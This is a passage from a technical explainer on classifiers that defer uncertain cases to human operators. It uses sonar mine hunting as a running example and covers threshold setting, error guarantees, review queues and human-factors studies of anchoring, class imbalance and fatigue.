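The example assumes that $p$ is calibrated, but Chow's rule does not need calibration everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the decision depends only on which side of each limit $p$ falls, so with $D=0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. In the mine example, the classifier could confuse 0.3 with 0.9 without changing any decision.

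The estimated probability that a contact is a mine has to be accurate near 0.0028, which is hard to verify. About three of every 1,000 contacts with that probability are mines, compared with one or two at half that probability. Telling the two groups apart requires checking several thousand contacts, nearly all of them clutter.

According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities contain significant errors, and they proposed separate thresholds for each class. Developers can also avoid using probabilities by trying pairs of thresholds on the raw scores of labelled contacts and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method of this kind, which reads the two thresholds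 off the ROC curve (a plot of the detection rate against the false-alarm rate). It reports that the method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has done better on real datasets. However, the method still needs enough mines in the validation set. One miss costs as much as 500 deferrals here, so in a set with 50 mines, the one or two with the lowest scores would determine the lower threshold.

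The example also assumes that the operator's error rates are the same at every value of $p$, which is probably wrong. A mine with a low score may be half buried or in shadow, and the operator, who sees the same image, would miss more than 10 percent of such mines. The operator may miss fewer of the mines with high scores, since these may be obvious to both the operator and the classifier. Learning to defer handles this by estimating the operator's accuracy for each case. A simpler fix is to measure the operator's error rates separately for low, middle and high scores and repeat the calculation for each band.

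### Guaranteeing an error rate

Someone also has to choose the penalty for a miss, such as 100 rather than 1,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that meaningful penalties are hard to set in many applications, and give the example of switching off an autopilot. In their method, the developer instead specifies a maximum selective risk, such as 1 percent, and the probability $\delta$ with which the risk may exceed that limit. The method needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and labelled validation cases that the classifier did not train on.

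The method sorts the validation cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the $n$ cases above the threshold, which the classifier would decide by itself, and the $e$ errors among them. The observed error rate $e/n$ could be low by luck, so the method computes an upper bound $b$ on the true rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta'$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $e$ errors or fewer in $n$ decisions if the true error rate is $b$. If $b$ is below the target, the method lowers the threshold so that the classifier decides more cases. Otherwise, it raises it. Each step halves the remaining range, so $m$ validation cases take about $\log_2 m$ steps. At each step, $b$ could fall below the true error rate by chance, so $\delta'$ is $\delta$ divided by the number of steps.

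Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on photographs with $\delta=0.001$. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they set a target error rate of 1 percent, and the classifier decided 79 percent of the test images with an error rate of 0.92 percent. On harder tasks, it had to defer many more images to meet the guarantee. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it decided only 21 percent of the images with a target of 2 percent. In all the reported tests, the error rate on new images stayed below the computed bound.

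### Later methods

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate threshold, it computes how likely the observed number of errors would be if the true error rate exceeded the target, and it accepts the threshold only if that likelihood is low. Each test can use only the cases that pass the threshold, so at 30 percent coverage, a validation set of 10,000 cases provides 3,000.

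Conformal methods often use a simpler condition. The algorithm in *LEC* (2025) accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is less than the target rate times the number of automatic decisions. With a target of 0.1 percent and 3,000 automatic decisions, that product is 3, so the threshold can have at most one error. If no threshold meets the condition, the algorithm reports that none is feasible, which is safer than returning the one that comes closest.

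This condition is more lenient than the binomial bound, which would put the error rate at up to 0.16 percent with 95 percent confidence after one error in 3,000 cases. LEC, short for "linear expectation constraints", limits the error rate on average over many repetitions of the calibration. A bound that holds with high probability is more useful to a navy that calibrates once and then relies on the result for a year.

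Selective risk is hard for conformal methods to control because it can rise as the threshold rises. If a classifier makes one error in ten decisions and a stricter threshold removes one of the nine correct ones, the error rate rises from 10 to about 11 percent. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by measuring how much the chosen threshold depends on individual cases and adjusting the guarantee accordingly. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept a case and another to determine how many classes the answer may contain. This method is of little use for separating mines from clutter, but it could help a classifier that names the type of mine.

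A low error rate per decision can still permit many errors in total. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the expected risk per automatic decision from the expected total risk across all of them. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, one survey with 900 automatic decisions would have about one error on average, and ten such surveys would have about nine. A captain about to enter a channel has more reason to care about the total for that channel than about the rate per decision.

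### How many cases a guarantee needs

If the classifier makes no errors on the validation cases, the binomial equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta'$. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 3,000 automatic decisions without an error give a bound of about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that confidence level, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free decisions.

Searching for the threshold increases the number of error-free decisions needed for the same guarantee. If the 3,000 decisions come from 4,000 validation cases, Geifman and El-Yaniv's search takes 12 steps, and the bound rises to about 0.18 percent. Returning it to 0.1 percent would take roughly 5,600 error-free decisions.

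For mine hunting, the larger problem is that the bound covers all errors together. In the thousand-contact example, 35 of the 900 automatically decided contacts were mines, so 3,000 such decisions would include about 117 mines. An overall error rate of 0.1 percent allows three errors, and if all three are misses, the classifier misses 2.6 percent of those mines. To bound the miss rate at 1 percent, the classifier would have to be tested on about 300 mines and miss none, and few exercises can plant that many realistic targets. A test with 50 mines and no misses bounds the miss rate at 5.8 percent.

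Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of the two kinds of error as an open problem. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses it with a method meant to limit both error rates at once among the cases the classifier decides. However, no statistical method can make up for mines missing from the validation set.

All these guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the validation cases. The binomial bound requires both sets to be independent draws from the same source. Sonar contacts are not independent, even when nothing changes between surveys, because a single boulder field can produce 40 nearly identical contacts. Three thousand contacts from three surveys therefore contain much less information than 3,000 from a hundred surveys, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

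### A quota for the operator

The third starting point is the operator's time. For example, an operator with 17 minutes per survey who spends 10 seconds on each contact can review about 100. If each survey has 1,000 contacts, the developer would sort the validation contacts by deferral score and set the threshold so that one in ten goes to the operator.

The quota should go to the contacts on which the operator helps most. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, write the quota as a limit on the share of cases that the system may defer, and derive the best rule from an extension of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. When all errors count the same, the rule amounts to deferring if

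$$P(m=y\mid x)-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)>\lambda$$

The left side is the operator's advantage in accuracy over the classifier. $\lambda$ is 0 without a quota and rises as the quota tightens. For the fish-trap contact from the previous section, the operator is right 97 percent of the time and the classifier 90 percent, so the advantage is 0.07. That contact would not go to the operator if enough other contacts had a larger advantage to fill the quota.

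When costs are unequal, contacts should be ranked by expected saving instead of by advantage. For the fallible operator in the cost example, deferring a contact saves 0.64 at $p=0.01$ and 0.20 at $p=0.05$, but loses 4.7 at $p=0.5$. The quota should therefore go first to contacts with about a 1 percent chance of being a mine. A system that ranks contacts by how close $p$ is to 0.5 would send the operator the wrong contacts.

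Charusaie and Samadi also prove that finding the best rule under a quota can be computationally intractable if the rule must treat identical cases identically. The difficulty is like that of packing a bag with items of different sizes without leaving a gap. They avoid it by allowing random choices. In a sonar system, if 20 contacts tie at the threshold and the operator has time for 10, the software would pick 10 at random.

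### Why a quota drifts

A threshold that defers 10 percent of the validation contacts will defer 10 percent of the contacts in a new survey only if the new contacts are equally difficult. If the vehicle moves to rougher ground, the same threshold might send the operator 300 contacts out of 1,000 instead of 100. Labelling them would take 50 minutes instead of 17, so the operator would have to work late, hurry, or leave 200 contacts unlabelled.

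The developer can instead fix the share, and always defer the 100 most doubtful contacts of each survey. This keeps the workload constant, but the threshold then shifts between surveys without anyone deciding to change it. In the thousand-contact example, the classifier would have been wrong on 45 of the 100 deferred contacts. If a harder survey has 300 contacts of about that difficulty, 200 of them stay with the classifier, which makes about 90 errors on them. With about 20 more errors on the 700 easier contacts, selective risk rises from 2.8 to about 12 percent, and nothing on the operator's screen shows the change.

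A developer can also combine a quota with costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the expected cost while keeping the share of deferred cases below a set value. Such a system reaches its quota on a hard survey but not on an easy one, so reaching it is a useful warning if the software displays it.

### Queues in content moderation

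When cases arrive continuously, those the operator has not reached form a queue. Content moderation has this problem on a large scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's report of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. They describe the usual practice as setting two fixed thresholds and sending posts that score between them to human review.

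In the model, the software keeps or removes each post as soon as it arrives, and can also queue it for review. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the post reaches the end of its lifetime, after which nobody views it. The modeled reviewers never make mistakes.

A simple case shows why a fixed threshold fails. Suppose one post arrives in every period, all posts look equally doubtful, and the reviewer needs two periods per post on average. A fixed threshold must then send either every post to review or none. If it sends none, the reviewer sits idle and corrects no errors. If it sends all of them, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, until posts wait longer than their lifetime and the reviews come too late to matter. The sensible policy is to review about half the posts, which no fixed threshold can do.

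Lykouris and Weng's rule compares the benefit of a review with the length of the queue. A post joins the queue if

$$\beta\,r\,\ell\;\geq\;Q$$

Here $r$ is the expected harm per period if nobody reviews the post, $\ell$ is its lifetime, $Q$ is the number of similar posts already waiting, and $\beta$ sets how much the harm counts against the delay. As the queue grows, only posts with a larger expected harm can join it.

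The simulation covered 500,000 periods with two types of post, one borderline and one probably harmless. Nine reviewers worked for the first four-fifths of each cycle and two for the remaining fifth. With the default $\beta$ and a lifetime of 500 periods, the rule adds a borderline post to the queue if at most five of its type are waiting, and a probably harmless one only if at most one of its type is waiting. The rule's average loss stayed close to that of a benchmark that was given the arrival rates and staffing in advance. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to the actual arrival rates and staffing but ignored the current queue.

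The expected harm $r$ also differs from closeness to the decision boundary. Some types of post are clearly harmful or harmless on average, but individual posts within them vary widely. Lykouris and Weng note that a post of such a type can deserve review more than a borderline post of a predictable type.

### A threshold that depends on the backlog

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study the same problem for language models that answer questions and can pass them to an expert. They derive an exact threshold, under which the system defers when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the expert's review plus the expected extra waiting that the question will cause for later ones. This extra waiting grows with the backlog, so the accuracy below which the system defers falls as the queue fills, and the system defers nothing when the queue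 is full.

The main experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Chow's rule would defer every answer with less than a 75 percent chance of being right. But the expert has only a 35 percent chance of finishing a review in any round, so the optimal policy's threshold is at most about 69 percent, and it is lower when questions are already waiting.

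The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at the start, and the system can estimate it only from the questions the expert answers. Saketos and colleagues therefore start from a pessimistic estimate. The system defers more at first, while still taking the queue into account, and defers less as evidence comes in.

They tested the method on two mathematics datasets and one of medical exam questions, with two small language models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. On the mathematics questions, this score was informative, and a policy that treated it as accurate did about as well as the basic learning method over 100,000 rounds. On the medical questions, the score was almost useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79 and 68 percent of the time. The policy that treated the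 score as accurate had an excess cost 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method. Accounting for the queue improved results greatly whenever reviews took time, but made no difference when the expert answered at once.

Both studies assume that the reviewer is always right, which makes deferral look better than it is. Lykouris and Weng used only simulated posts, and Saketos and colleagues combined real model answers with a simulated queue. Mine hunting also differs in that many vehicles deliver their data in one batch when they return, so the software can rank the whole survey before the operator starts. A continuous queue arises only if vehicles report after each survey line or if several vehicles share one operator.

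The main idea still applies because a backlog raises the cost of deferral. If that cost rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the mine example, the range in which the fallible operator should decide shrinks from 0.0028–0.068 to about 0.006–0.041. Above a cost of about 0.84, the operator should get no contacts.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. The right end, at 100 percent coverage, is the error rate of the classifier alone. Moving left means deferring more cases. In the thousand-contact example, the selective risk is 7.0 percent at full coverage and 2.8 percent at 90 percent coverage. If the deferral score carried no information, the curve would stay flat at 7.0 percent. A perfect score would defer exactly the 70 errors, so the curve would reach zero at 93 percent coverage.

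The table gives six points on the curve that Geifman and El-Yaniv measured on CIFAR-10 test images. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Classifier errors left per 100 images | Errors removed per 100 extra deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 5.6 | – |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 4.7 | 50 |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 3.5 | 40 |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 2.3 | 34 |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 1.3 | 22 |
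| 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 9 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold. The classifier would have got half of the additional deferred images wrong at first, but fewer than one in ten by the last step. Chow described this trade-off in 1970. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve of errors against deferrals equals the rejection threshold, so each further reduction in errors takes more deferrals than the one before.

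The curve leaves out the operator's errors, so the developer must account for them separately. If the operator is wrong on 12 percent of the deferred cases, as in the thousand-contact example, the last step in the table removes 9 errors per 100 deferrals and adds 12. Selective risk keeps falling, but total errors rise. When errors count equally, deferral should stop where the slope reaches the operator's error rate plus the cost of the review.

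The left end of the curve is less reliable than the rest because fewer cases remain there. At 20 percent coverage of 1,000 contacts, 200 remain, so one error changes the selective risk by half a percentage point. If the curve turns upward there even with many cases, the classifier is making errors at its highest confidence, and a stricter threshold will not remove them.

A curve is also a good way to compare two deferral scores, provided they are compared at the coverage the system will use. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the highest class probability gave an error rate of 10 percent at 60 percent coverage, while Monte Carlo dropout gave more than 20 percent. The two scores performed almost identically on the CIFAR datasets. For mine hunting, the developer should draw separate curves for misses and false alarms, because clutter far outnumbers mines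 and a combined curve would mostly reflect clutter.

### When to reset the threshold

The developer has to set a new threshold after any change to the classifier, because a score of 0.80 may correspond to a different error rate after retraining, even if the new classifier is more accurate overall. The same applies after a change to the sonar, resolution or image processing. The developer then has to repeat the validation, ideally with cases not used to choose the previous threshold.

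The threshold also shifts when mines become more or less common, even if the mines and the clutter look the same as before. Suppose a classifier is calibrated for exercises in which 5 percent of the contacts are mines, and the navy then uses it where 0.5 percent are. A contact with a stated probability of 0.068 now has a true probability of about 0.007. Under the old limits, the system would call it a mine, although it should now go to the operator. To keep the limits at true probabilities of 0.0028 and 0.068, the system has to defer contacts with stated probabilities between about 0.028 and 0.44. This correction will often be necessary because exercises usually need a high density of targets to produce enough data.

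The consequences of misses and delays can change while the classifier stays the same, and so can the operator. A miss is more serious in a channel that is about to carry a passenger ferry than in one that only unmanned vessels will use. The upper limit is lower when the operator is tired or less experienced, and waiting is less of a problem when a second operator is on watch. The developer can prepare thresholds for a few such situations so that nobody has to work them out during a mission.

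The share of deferred contacts gives the earliest sign of trouble because it needs no labels. If a threshold normally defers 10 percent of contacts, and contacts were independent, about 95 percent of surveys with 1,000 contacts would defer between 80 and 120. Contacts come in clusters, so the normal range is wider and has to be estimated from earlier surveys. A count far above that range means the operator will fall behind. A count far below it may mean that the seabed is easy or that the classifier has become too confident under new conditions. Someone should check a sample of its automatic decisions before accepting the lower count as good news.

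## Presenting deferred cases to the operator

The cost calculations for the threshold used fixed error rates for the operator, such as missing 10 percent of the mines. In experiments, people's error rates change with what the screen shows beside the image, which other cases they see, and how long they have been working. When an operator misses more mines, fewer contacts are worth referring to them, so the best threshold also changes.

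### Searching for mines with an imperfect aid

The experiments closest to mine hunting concern full review, with an ATR that marks suspected mines. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people at Dalhousie University in Canada looked for mines in sonar images. They were 20 years old on average and had no experience of mine detection. Half the images contained a simulated mine, and participants clicked either on the mine or on a "no mine" button. They completed two blocks of 50 images without the ATR and two blocks of 100 with it. The ATR drew a box around anything it classified as a mine.

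The researchers varied the kind of error the ATR made but kept the total constant.

| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses on 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Images the ATR got right | 83% | 83% |

Every participant used both settings. The researchers told one randomly chosen group which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect, and told the other group nothing.

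The uninformed group was more ready to report mines when the ATR raised more false alarms, although mines were equally common in both blocks. The informed group's readiness hardly changed, and that group also trusted the ATR more. A navy that changes its ATR's threshold should therefore tell the operators, or their own judgments may shift with it.

Knowing the false-alarm rate did not make participants better at telling mines from other objects. On average, they were right on 84 percent of images in their second block without the ATR, 81 percent with the low setting and 82 percent with the high one. They were significantly worse at telling mines from clutter with the high setting than in that second block without the ATR. If a person and an ATR with these accuracies made their errors independently, the best way of combining their judgments would be right about 90 percent of the time, but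 the participants got none of that benefit. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since they were right on only 70 percent of images in their first block without the ATR.

A 2023 experiment at the same university added an adviser presented as a human "co-commander" in the next room, whose advice actually came from the computer. Fifty students judged 340 sonar images, first giving their own answer, then seeing the advice of an ATR and the co-commander, and then giving a final answer. The co-commander's advice was wrong on 27 percent of the images, and the ATR's was wrong on about 31 percent. Most of the ATR's errors were false alarms for one group of students and misses for the other.

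Trust in the ATR fell during the session in both groups, and the kind of error made no clear difference to this. But when the ATR mostly missed mines, participants trusted the co-commander slightly more and became more confident in themselves. They may have noticed mines that the ATR had left unmarked and credited themselves or the co-commander. The published results cover trust but not accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the extra confidence was justified.

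Adding a second adviser can also make it easy for the operator to ignore the advice. When there are only two possible answers and the advisers disagree, one of them must agree with the operator's first answer, which gives that answer a two-to-one majority.

### Anchoring on the classifier's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to favor an answer seen before making up one's own mind. It is a particular danger under deferral because the classifier's answers are least reliable on the cases it defers. In the thousand-contact example, the classifier would have been right on only 55 percent of the deferred cases.

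*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of presenting deferred cases. The task was to say whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A classifier scored each photograph, and the system deferred the roughly 1 percent with scores between two thresholds. The classifier was right on 97.8 percent of the photographs it kept and 57.7 percent of those it deferred.

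Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online. Each judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each display. The last two values in the table follow from averages that the researchers report.

| What the screen showed with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the classifier had deferred | 61.9% |
| The classifier's answer | about 56% |
| The notice and the answer | about 59% |

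These accuracies are far below the roughly 96 percent that individual volunteers had achieved on a broader set of photographs from the same project. Those volunteers were different people, but the gap is large enough to show that an operator's average accuracy is a poor estimate of their accuracy on deferred cases.

The notice raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated more because they expected a hard photograph, but they did not analyse response times, which might have tested this. Showing the classifier's answer lowered accuracy, because the harm from wrong answers outweighed the benefit of right ones. When only the answer was on the screen, participants gained 5.1 points on the photographs the classifier had right and lost 8.7 on those it had wrong. They also followed the classifier more often when they were unsure themselves.

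The asymmetry can arise even if people find wrong answers no more persuasive than right ones. Without seeing the classifier's answer, participants were right on about 66 percent of the photographs that the classifier got right and 51 percent of those it got wrong. Right answers from the classifier could therefore correct at most 34 percent of judgments, while wrong answers could spoil up to 51 percent. In both cases, about one in six of the judgments that differed from the classifier's switched to match it.

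This gives a way to estimate when showing the answer helps. Let $a$ be the share of deferred cases that the classifier gets right, and $s$ the share of differing judgments that switch. Let $h_1$ be the operator's accuracy, without seeing the answer, on the cases the classifier gets right, and $h_0$ the operator's accuracy on those it gets wrong. Showing the answer changes the operator's accuracy by

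$$\Delta = s\,\big[a\,(1-h_1)-(1-a)\,h_0\big]$$

With the values from the experiment, $\Delta$ is positive only if $a$ is above about 0.60. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly half, which made the harm larger than it would be in use. If the classifier had been right on 57.7 percent, as it was on the full deferred set, showing its answer would have lowered human accuracy by only about 0.3 points. At 55 percent, as in the thousand-contact example, the drop would be about 0.7 points.

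In mine detection, the kind of error matters more than the total number of errors. A wrong "clutter" label can lead the operator to dismiss a mine they would otherwise have detected, while a wrong "mine" label can only cause a false alarm. Showing the classifier's label only when it is "mine" would not solve this, because operators would soon learn that the classifier had called any unlabeled contact clutter.

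### Showing, withholding or delaying the answer

Bondi and colleagues' results support withholding the classifier's answer. Banerjee and colleagues object that this leaves people to solve the hardest cases without help. But a screen can help the operator without showing that answer, for example by displaying an image of the same contact from another pass, the range at which the sonar recorded it, or a chart of nearby wrecks and fishing grounds.

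The deferral notice can also reveal which answer the classifier favors. In the cost example for mines, the system defers contacts with a 0.28 to 6.8 percent probability of being a mine. An operator who knows this rule can infer from the notice that the classifier rated the contact as almost certainly clutter. In the Serengeti experiment, the notice revealed little about which answer was more likely, because the system deferred cases near the middle of the classifier's range.

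A third option, used in the 2023 mine experiment, is to show the classifier's answer only after the operator has recorded their own. This gives the developer a judgment that the classifier has not influenced, which is needed to measure the operator's accuracy and to train on the operator's labels later. However, if the operator can then change the answer, the delay may only postpone the anchoring. The mine experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, and Bondi and colleagues did not test a delay, so neither study shows how much the delay helps.

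The system could instead keep the operator's answer and order another sonar pass for some disagreements. A second pass is most useful for contacts that the classifier would call a mine and the operator calls clutter. In the thousand-contact example, if the classifier and operator err independently within each class, about 36 of the 100 deferred contacts would be in this group, and on average just over one of those would be a mine. With a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a second pass that always settles the question is worthwhile if it is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. It would be worth less if the classifier and operator tend to miss the same mines, which is likely.

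### When one class dominates the deferred set

A deferral rule also determines the mix of cases that the operator sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured this mix for three rules. The first uses the highest class probability, the second compares the classifier's confidence with an estimate of the person's, and the third is trained together with the classifier. On chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.21 percent of the training images, the rules deferred 10 percent of all images (90 percent coverage) but 48.3, 46 and 38.1 percent of the rarer class, respectively.

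The rare class was still a minority of the deferred X-rays, about 12 to 16 percent if it was as rare in the test images as in training. The thousand-contact example has a similar mix, with 15 mines among the 100 deferred contacts.

The deferred set can become much more one-sided when a class is scarce in the training data but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing training examples of one class. On a set of tweets, that class's share of the deferred set rose from about half to about 90 percent with all three rules. On photographs of galaxies, the increase was the same with two of the rules, but the share rose to only 67 percent with the third. A sonar classifier could likewise defer mostly one kind of clutter if that clutter was rare in training but covers the search area.

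To test how people respond to a one-sided set, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the data of the 226 who stayed on the task. Each participant judged 150 photographs of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". The researchers told participants that a model had deferred these images, but not how many belonged to each class, and gave them no feedback. They drew the images for all three groups from the same two pools, so the groups differed only in the proportions of the two classes.

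| Deferred set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth, half non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The values marked "about" follow from the other figures.)

Participants did worse on whichever class was common and better on the rare class, although the gain was statistically clear only for non-smooth galaxies. With the two classes weighted equally, accuracy was between 72 and 75 percent in every group, so a set made up mostly of one class hardly affected people's ability to tell the galaxies apart. Overall accuracy fell because 90 percent of the images came from the class on which participants did worse.

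The participants gave the rare answer far too often. In the group with 90 percent smooth galaxies, they answered "non-smooth" about 43 percent of the time, although this was right for only 10 percent of the images. If they had made errors at the same rates as the balanced group, they would have given that answer about 33 percent of the time, so they shifted their answers towards an even split rather than just failing to adapt to the mix.

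Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants behaved like students taking a test, who begin to doubt themselves when the correct answer seems to be "B" many times in a row and change some answers to match the pattern they expected. In the one-sided groups, the longer a participant had been giving the same answer, the less likely a switch was to be right. The balanced group did not show this decline.

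The evidence from switching is weaker than it looks. When 90 percent of the galaxies are smooth, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth", and a switch to "non-smooth" is usually wrong. Switches would therefore become less accurate after longer runs even if nobody was trying to balance their answers. The excess of rare answers is better evidence, but Pesenti and colleagues describe the explanation as exploratory.

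### Rare targets and missed mines

Research on visual search has found the opposite error, known as the low-prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues summarise that when targets appear in no more than about 10 percent of images, people miss them more often and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Wolfe and colleagues found the effect in newly trained airport baggage screeners, and Evans and colleagues found it in breast cancer screening. The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see.

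If most deferred contacts are clutter, the test-taker's effect would make the operator raise more false alarms, and the low-prevalence effect would make the operator miss more mines. Suppose that 5 of 100 deferred contacts are mines and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points would add an average of 9.5 false alarms. Raising the miss rate by ten points would add an average of 0.5 misses, which is as bad as 50 false alarms.

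For a sonar operator who judges a small image of one contact, extra misses are probably a greater danger than the test-taker's effect. Baggage screeners search a crowded image and know that weapons are rare. Participants in the galaxy study judged one object in the centre of the image and did not know how common each type was. The sonar operator's task is like the one in the galaxy study, but the operator knows, as baggage screeners do, that most objects are harmless. That knowledge makes the test-taker's effect less likely.

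Unequal costs make this danger worse. Under the cost-based rule, fewer than 7 in 100 deferred contacts would be mines, compared with 15 in 100 in the thousand-contact example. The rule with the lowest calculated cost may therefore lead operators to miss more mines than was assumed in the calculation. The developer should measure the operator's miss rate on a set with the expected share of mines, and then recalculate the thresholds.

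Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. They did not test this, but it is easy to do, and a similar disclosure kept the informed group in Knocton and colleagues' experiment from following the ATR's setting. It could reduce the test-taker's effect by correcting a false expectation. It is less clear that it would help with the low-prevalence effect, since the baggage screeners presumably knew that weapons were rare and still missed them.

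### How tiredness changes the decision to defer

How quickly people tire depends on the work. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but 72 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also analysed labels from 2,571 online annotators, who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 annotators lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half, and nine of them had also failed the dataset's attention checks. The participants in the galaxy study showed no decline over 150 images.

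An operator who labels 100 sonar contacts in about 17 minutes may not tire much during a single survey. Several surveys in a row, or one at the end of a long watch, could be more tiring.

Ordinary learning to defer compares the classifier's confidence with a fixed estimate of the operator's accuracy on each kind of case. Mou and colleagues let that estimate change during the session. Their rule defers case $x$ at step $t$ when

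$$P(m_t=y\mid x,H_t)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

where $m_t$ is the operator's answer at that step and $H_t$ is the record of the session so far, including which of the operator's earlier answers turned out to be right. The right side does not depend on time, because an image is equally hard for the classifier at any hour. So tracking the operator can help only if the operator is better than the classifier at some times and worse at others. If the operator is better on a certain kind of contact even when tired, those contacts should go to the operator all day.

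Mou and colleagues estimate the left side with a recurrent network, which passes a running summary from each case to the next. At every step, the network receives the image's features and whether the operator's last known answer was right. When the classifier decides a case itself, the operator gives no answer to check, so the network reuses the most recent result. A simpler version learns a separate deferral output for each position in the session and uses no feedback.

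### Tests with simulated and real answers

Training such a rule requires one person's answers, in order, to a very large number of images. No existing dataset has these, so Mou and colleagues simulated the person. They cut the CIFAR-10 photographs into sequences of 50 and set the simulated person's probability of being right to follow a real annotator's accuracy curve. The table gives the combined accuracy of the classifier and the simulated person for three such curves.

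| Annotator | How accuracy changed during the session | Rule that ignores time | Recurrent rule | Recurrent rule without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect, then a steep fall | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | A brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | Early improvement, late decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The largest gain came from annotator 454, who passed only six of ten attention checks and seems to have stopped paying attention partway through. The other two annotators passed enough checks to count as attentive, and their curves gained 2.2 and 0.9 points.

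Feedback added at most 0.4 points. Most of the improvement came from what the network had learned in training about when the person's accuracy would fall. In mine hunting, it may take a diver or a camera to establish whether the operator was right, long after the session has ended, so a navy would probably have to use the version without feedback. That version needs good records of how each operator's accuracy changes over a watch.

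Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. These gains are encouragingly close to the simulated ones, because real people make more mistakes on some images than on others, which the simulation had ignored. But the researchers had drawn each training curve from the same 200 answers that they replayed, so the test cannot show whether an annotator would follow the same curve on another day.

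Further simulations tested annotators who departed from the learned curve. When the simulated annotator 1004 became 15 points less accurate for five images, the recurrent rule's advantage during the lapse shrank from 2.2 to 0.7 points. The researchers also extended the sessions by ten images. When annotator 54 was ten points less accurate than at the end of the learned curve, the recurrent rule did 1.6 points worse than the rule that ignored time, while the simpler version, which reused its last deferral output, stayed slightly ahead.

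Ordinary tiredness may often be too slight to justify a deferral rule that tracks it. In an experiment with chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of tiredness from a study of 117,402 reports by resident radiologists and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting changes were too small to affect the deferral decision, so the researchers exaggerated them. The combined system's area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) then rose from 0.792 to 0.837, which they describe as the result of a stress test, not an estimate of real performance.

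The rule can also miss an operator's recovery from fatigue, because it defers fewer cases when it estimates that the operator is tired and so gets fewer answers on which to base a new estimate. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case just to check. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers.

### Counting the operator's cases

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the operator's accuracy depend on the number of cases already deferred instead of the time. In their model, the operator improves during a short warm-up and then tires according to

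$$w(n)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_0)}}$$

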